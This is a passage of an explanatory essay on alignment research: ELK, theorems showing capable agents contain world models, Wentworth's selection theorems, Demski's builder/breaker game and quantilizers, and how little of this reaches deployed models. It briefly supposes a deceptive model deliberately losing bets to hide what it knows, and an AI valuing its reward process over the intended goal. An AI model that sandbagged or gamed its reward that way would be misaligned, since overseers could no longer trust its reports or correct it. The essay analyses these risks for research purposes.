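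The method wouldn't solve ELK, though. It requires the outsider to name the states and set goals in terms of them, and the agent to see which state it is in. In ELK's vault example, people don't know how to express "the diamond is gone" in the predictor's terms, and they can't tell whether a goal about the diamond has been met when a thief fools the camera. The method also requires the agent to try to win its bets. A deceptive model could lose some of them deliberately, giving the outsider a false picture of what it knew.

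The theorem also permits ignorance about rare events. Suppose an action leads to disaster once in 10,000 times, and again let δ be 0.1. With n = 101, the bound on the error is about 15 times the probability itself, so an estimate of zero would satisfy it. The bound doesn't fall below the true probability until the agent can handle goals with about 22,000 steps. The theorem is therefore of little use for learning about rare catastrophes unless the agent is extremely good at very long tasks.

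The theorem takes the agent's goals as given, so it doesn't help us find out what goals a model has. Richens and colleagues also say it doesn't show that the agent uses its world model to plan.

Other researchers have since relaxed some of the conditions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, allows agents that act partly at random, if δ is below one half, and worlds that the agent can't fully see. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires good performance only on average. If one option succeeds 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, an agent that picks the worse one with probability w has a success rate of 0.9 − 0.8w. Compared with the best possible rate of 0.9, its shortfall is

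δ = 0.8w / 0.9

An average shortfall of 5 percent therefore means that the agent picks the worse option less than 6 percent of the time. Nayebi proves that when the agent can't see everything, it needs a memory that separates histories with clearly different futures.

These theorems apply to more realistic agents, but Nayebi notes that no such theorem can prove that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Training that rewards a perfect picture may never test whether the diamond behind the picture is real. Nayebi also shows that even an exact model of each action's effects doesn't generally determine what would have happened in the same circumstances after a different action. An adviser who needs such counterfactuals, as in the ELK report's scheme for choosing goals, has to get them from somewhere else.

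### Work that combines the approaches

Nayebi calls these results selection theorems, after a programme that Wentworth (2021) proposed in *Selection Theorems*. A selection theorem describes what kinds of agents a broad class of environments will select for. Wentworth first asks for an agent's "type signature", meaning what sort of thing a goal or a world model is and how the two fit together. For example, a goal might assign numbers to states of the world, or to the latent variables that human goals seem to concern.

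Such theorems would connect agent foundations to machine learning, because training is a form of selection. Wentworth hopes they will identify structures that appear in many kinds of networks, so that tools for reading a network would still work after its developers changed its design. He also wants a guarantee that no dangerous thinking bypasses those structures. The world-model theorems are a step towards the first goal, but they don't locate the model inside the network or guarantee anything about what else the network is doing.

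Wentworth thinks existing theorems about rational choice don't yet describe real agents well because their hidden assumptions are too strong, particularly for people. A couple of years later, a reader who liked the programme reported that little research had been done on it. The recent theorems have come mostly from people outside MIRI.

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski suggests another way to combine the two programmes, which is to use ARC's game to discover which words need definitions. If a builder and a breaker discussing a plan for the whole of alignment keep getting stuck on words such as "optimization", "values" or "beliefs", those are the words to define. Theorists then have a reason to define one concept rather than another, because a particular plan needs the definition.

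He treats the game as cooperative, and thinks it naturally starts with rough plans and rough objections. Once the breaker has only minor technical objections left, the plan probably deserves a more formal statement. The builder can also argue only that a plan will probably work, as long as the assumptions are explicit.

Demski wants plans that rely on few assumptions, and preferably ones with more than one argument for their safety. If three arguments each rely on a different two of the same three assumptions, one argument will still hold if any one assumption is false, which a single argument relying on that assumption would not.

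He also doubts that every useful concept has to withstand unlimited optimization, as Wentworth's "True Names" do. His example is the quantilizer, an AI that considers a range of fairly safe actions, such as those a person might take, and picks at random from the most useful fraction q. If an ordinary action from this range is disastrous with probability p, the quantilizer's action is disastrous with probability at most

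p / q

With p at one in a million and q at 1 percent, the risk is at most one in 10,000. A smaller q makes the AI optimize harder and weakens the guarantee, but people can calculate how much optimization is too much. They need a range of actions that is fairly safe, but not an exact definition of "disastrous".

A commenter objected that the game can mislead researchers, because a builder who avoids every speculative danger could end up exploring a small, contorted set of ideas. Suppose developers reward an AI for approaching a diamond. A breaker says that the AI might learn to value the reward process instead of diamonds, so the builder gives up on simple rewards and invents something complicated. The commenter thought that experiments could show when an AI learns to value one rather than the other, and that the problem might turn out to be best solved with simple rewards.

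Demski replied that a builder is free to make this argument, and that people should return to a rejected idea when they get stuck elsewhere. He suggested that if they treat every counterexample as final, the problem may be how they play the game. His reply works for his probabilistic version of the game. In ARC's version, a plausible counterexample is enough to reject the method, even if there is evidence that the failure is unlikely.

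### Effects on deployed models

No company is known to use a training method from either programme for a deployed model. Learning from human feedback changed how companies train chatbots, but it predates ARC, and a simple form of it is Christiano's first example of a method that fails in the worst case. ARC has so far used its newer methods to train only a toy network.

Agent foundations has had even less effect on how companies try to align their models, but the general theory of agents has influenced research on training. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) argues for language models that simulate agents' environments, citing a 2025 proof, evidently the one by Richens and colleagues, that broadly capable agents must have learned a world model. The project is meant to make agents more capable. Richens and colleagues had noted that an accurate world model can help an agent pursue any well-defined objective,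 so the same improvement would also help an agent whose objective its makers had got wrong.
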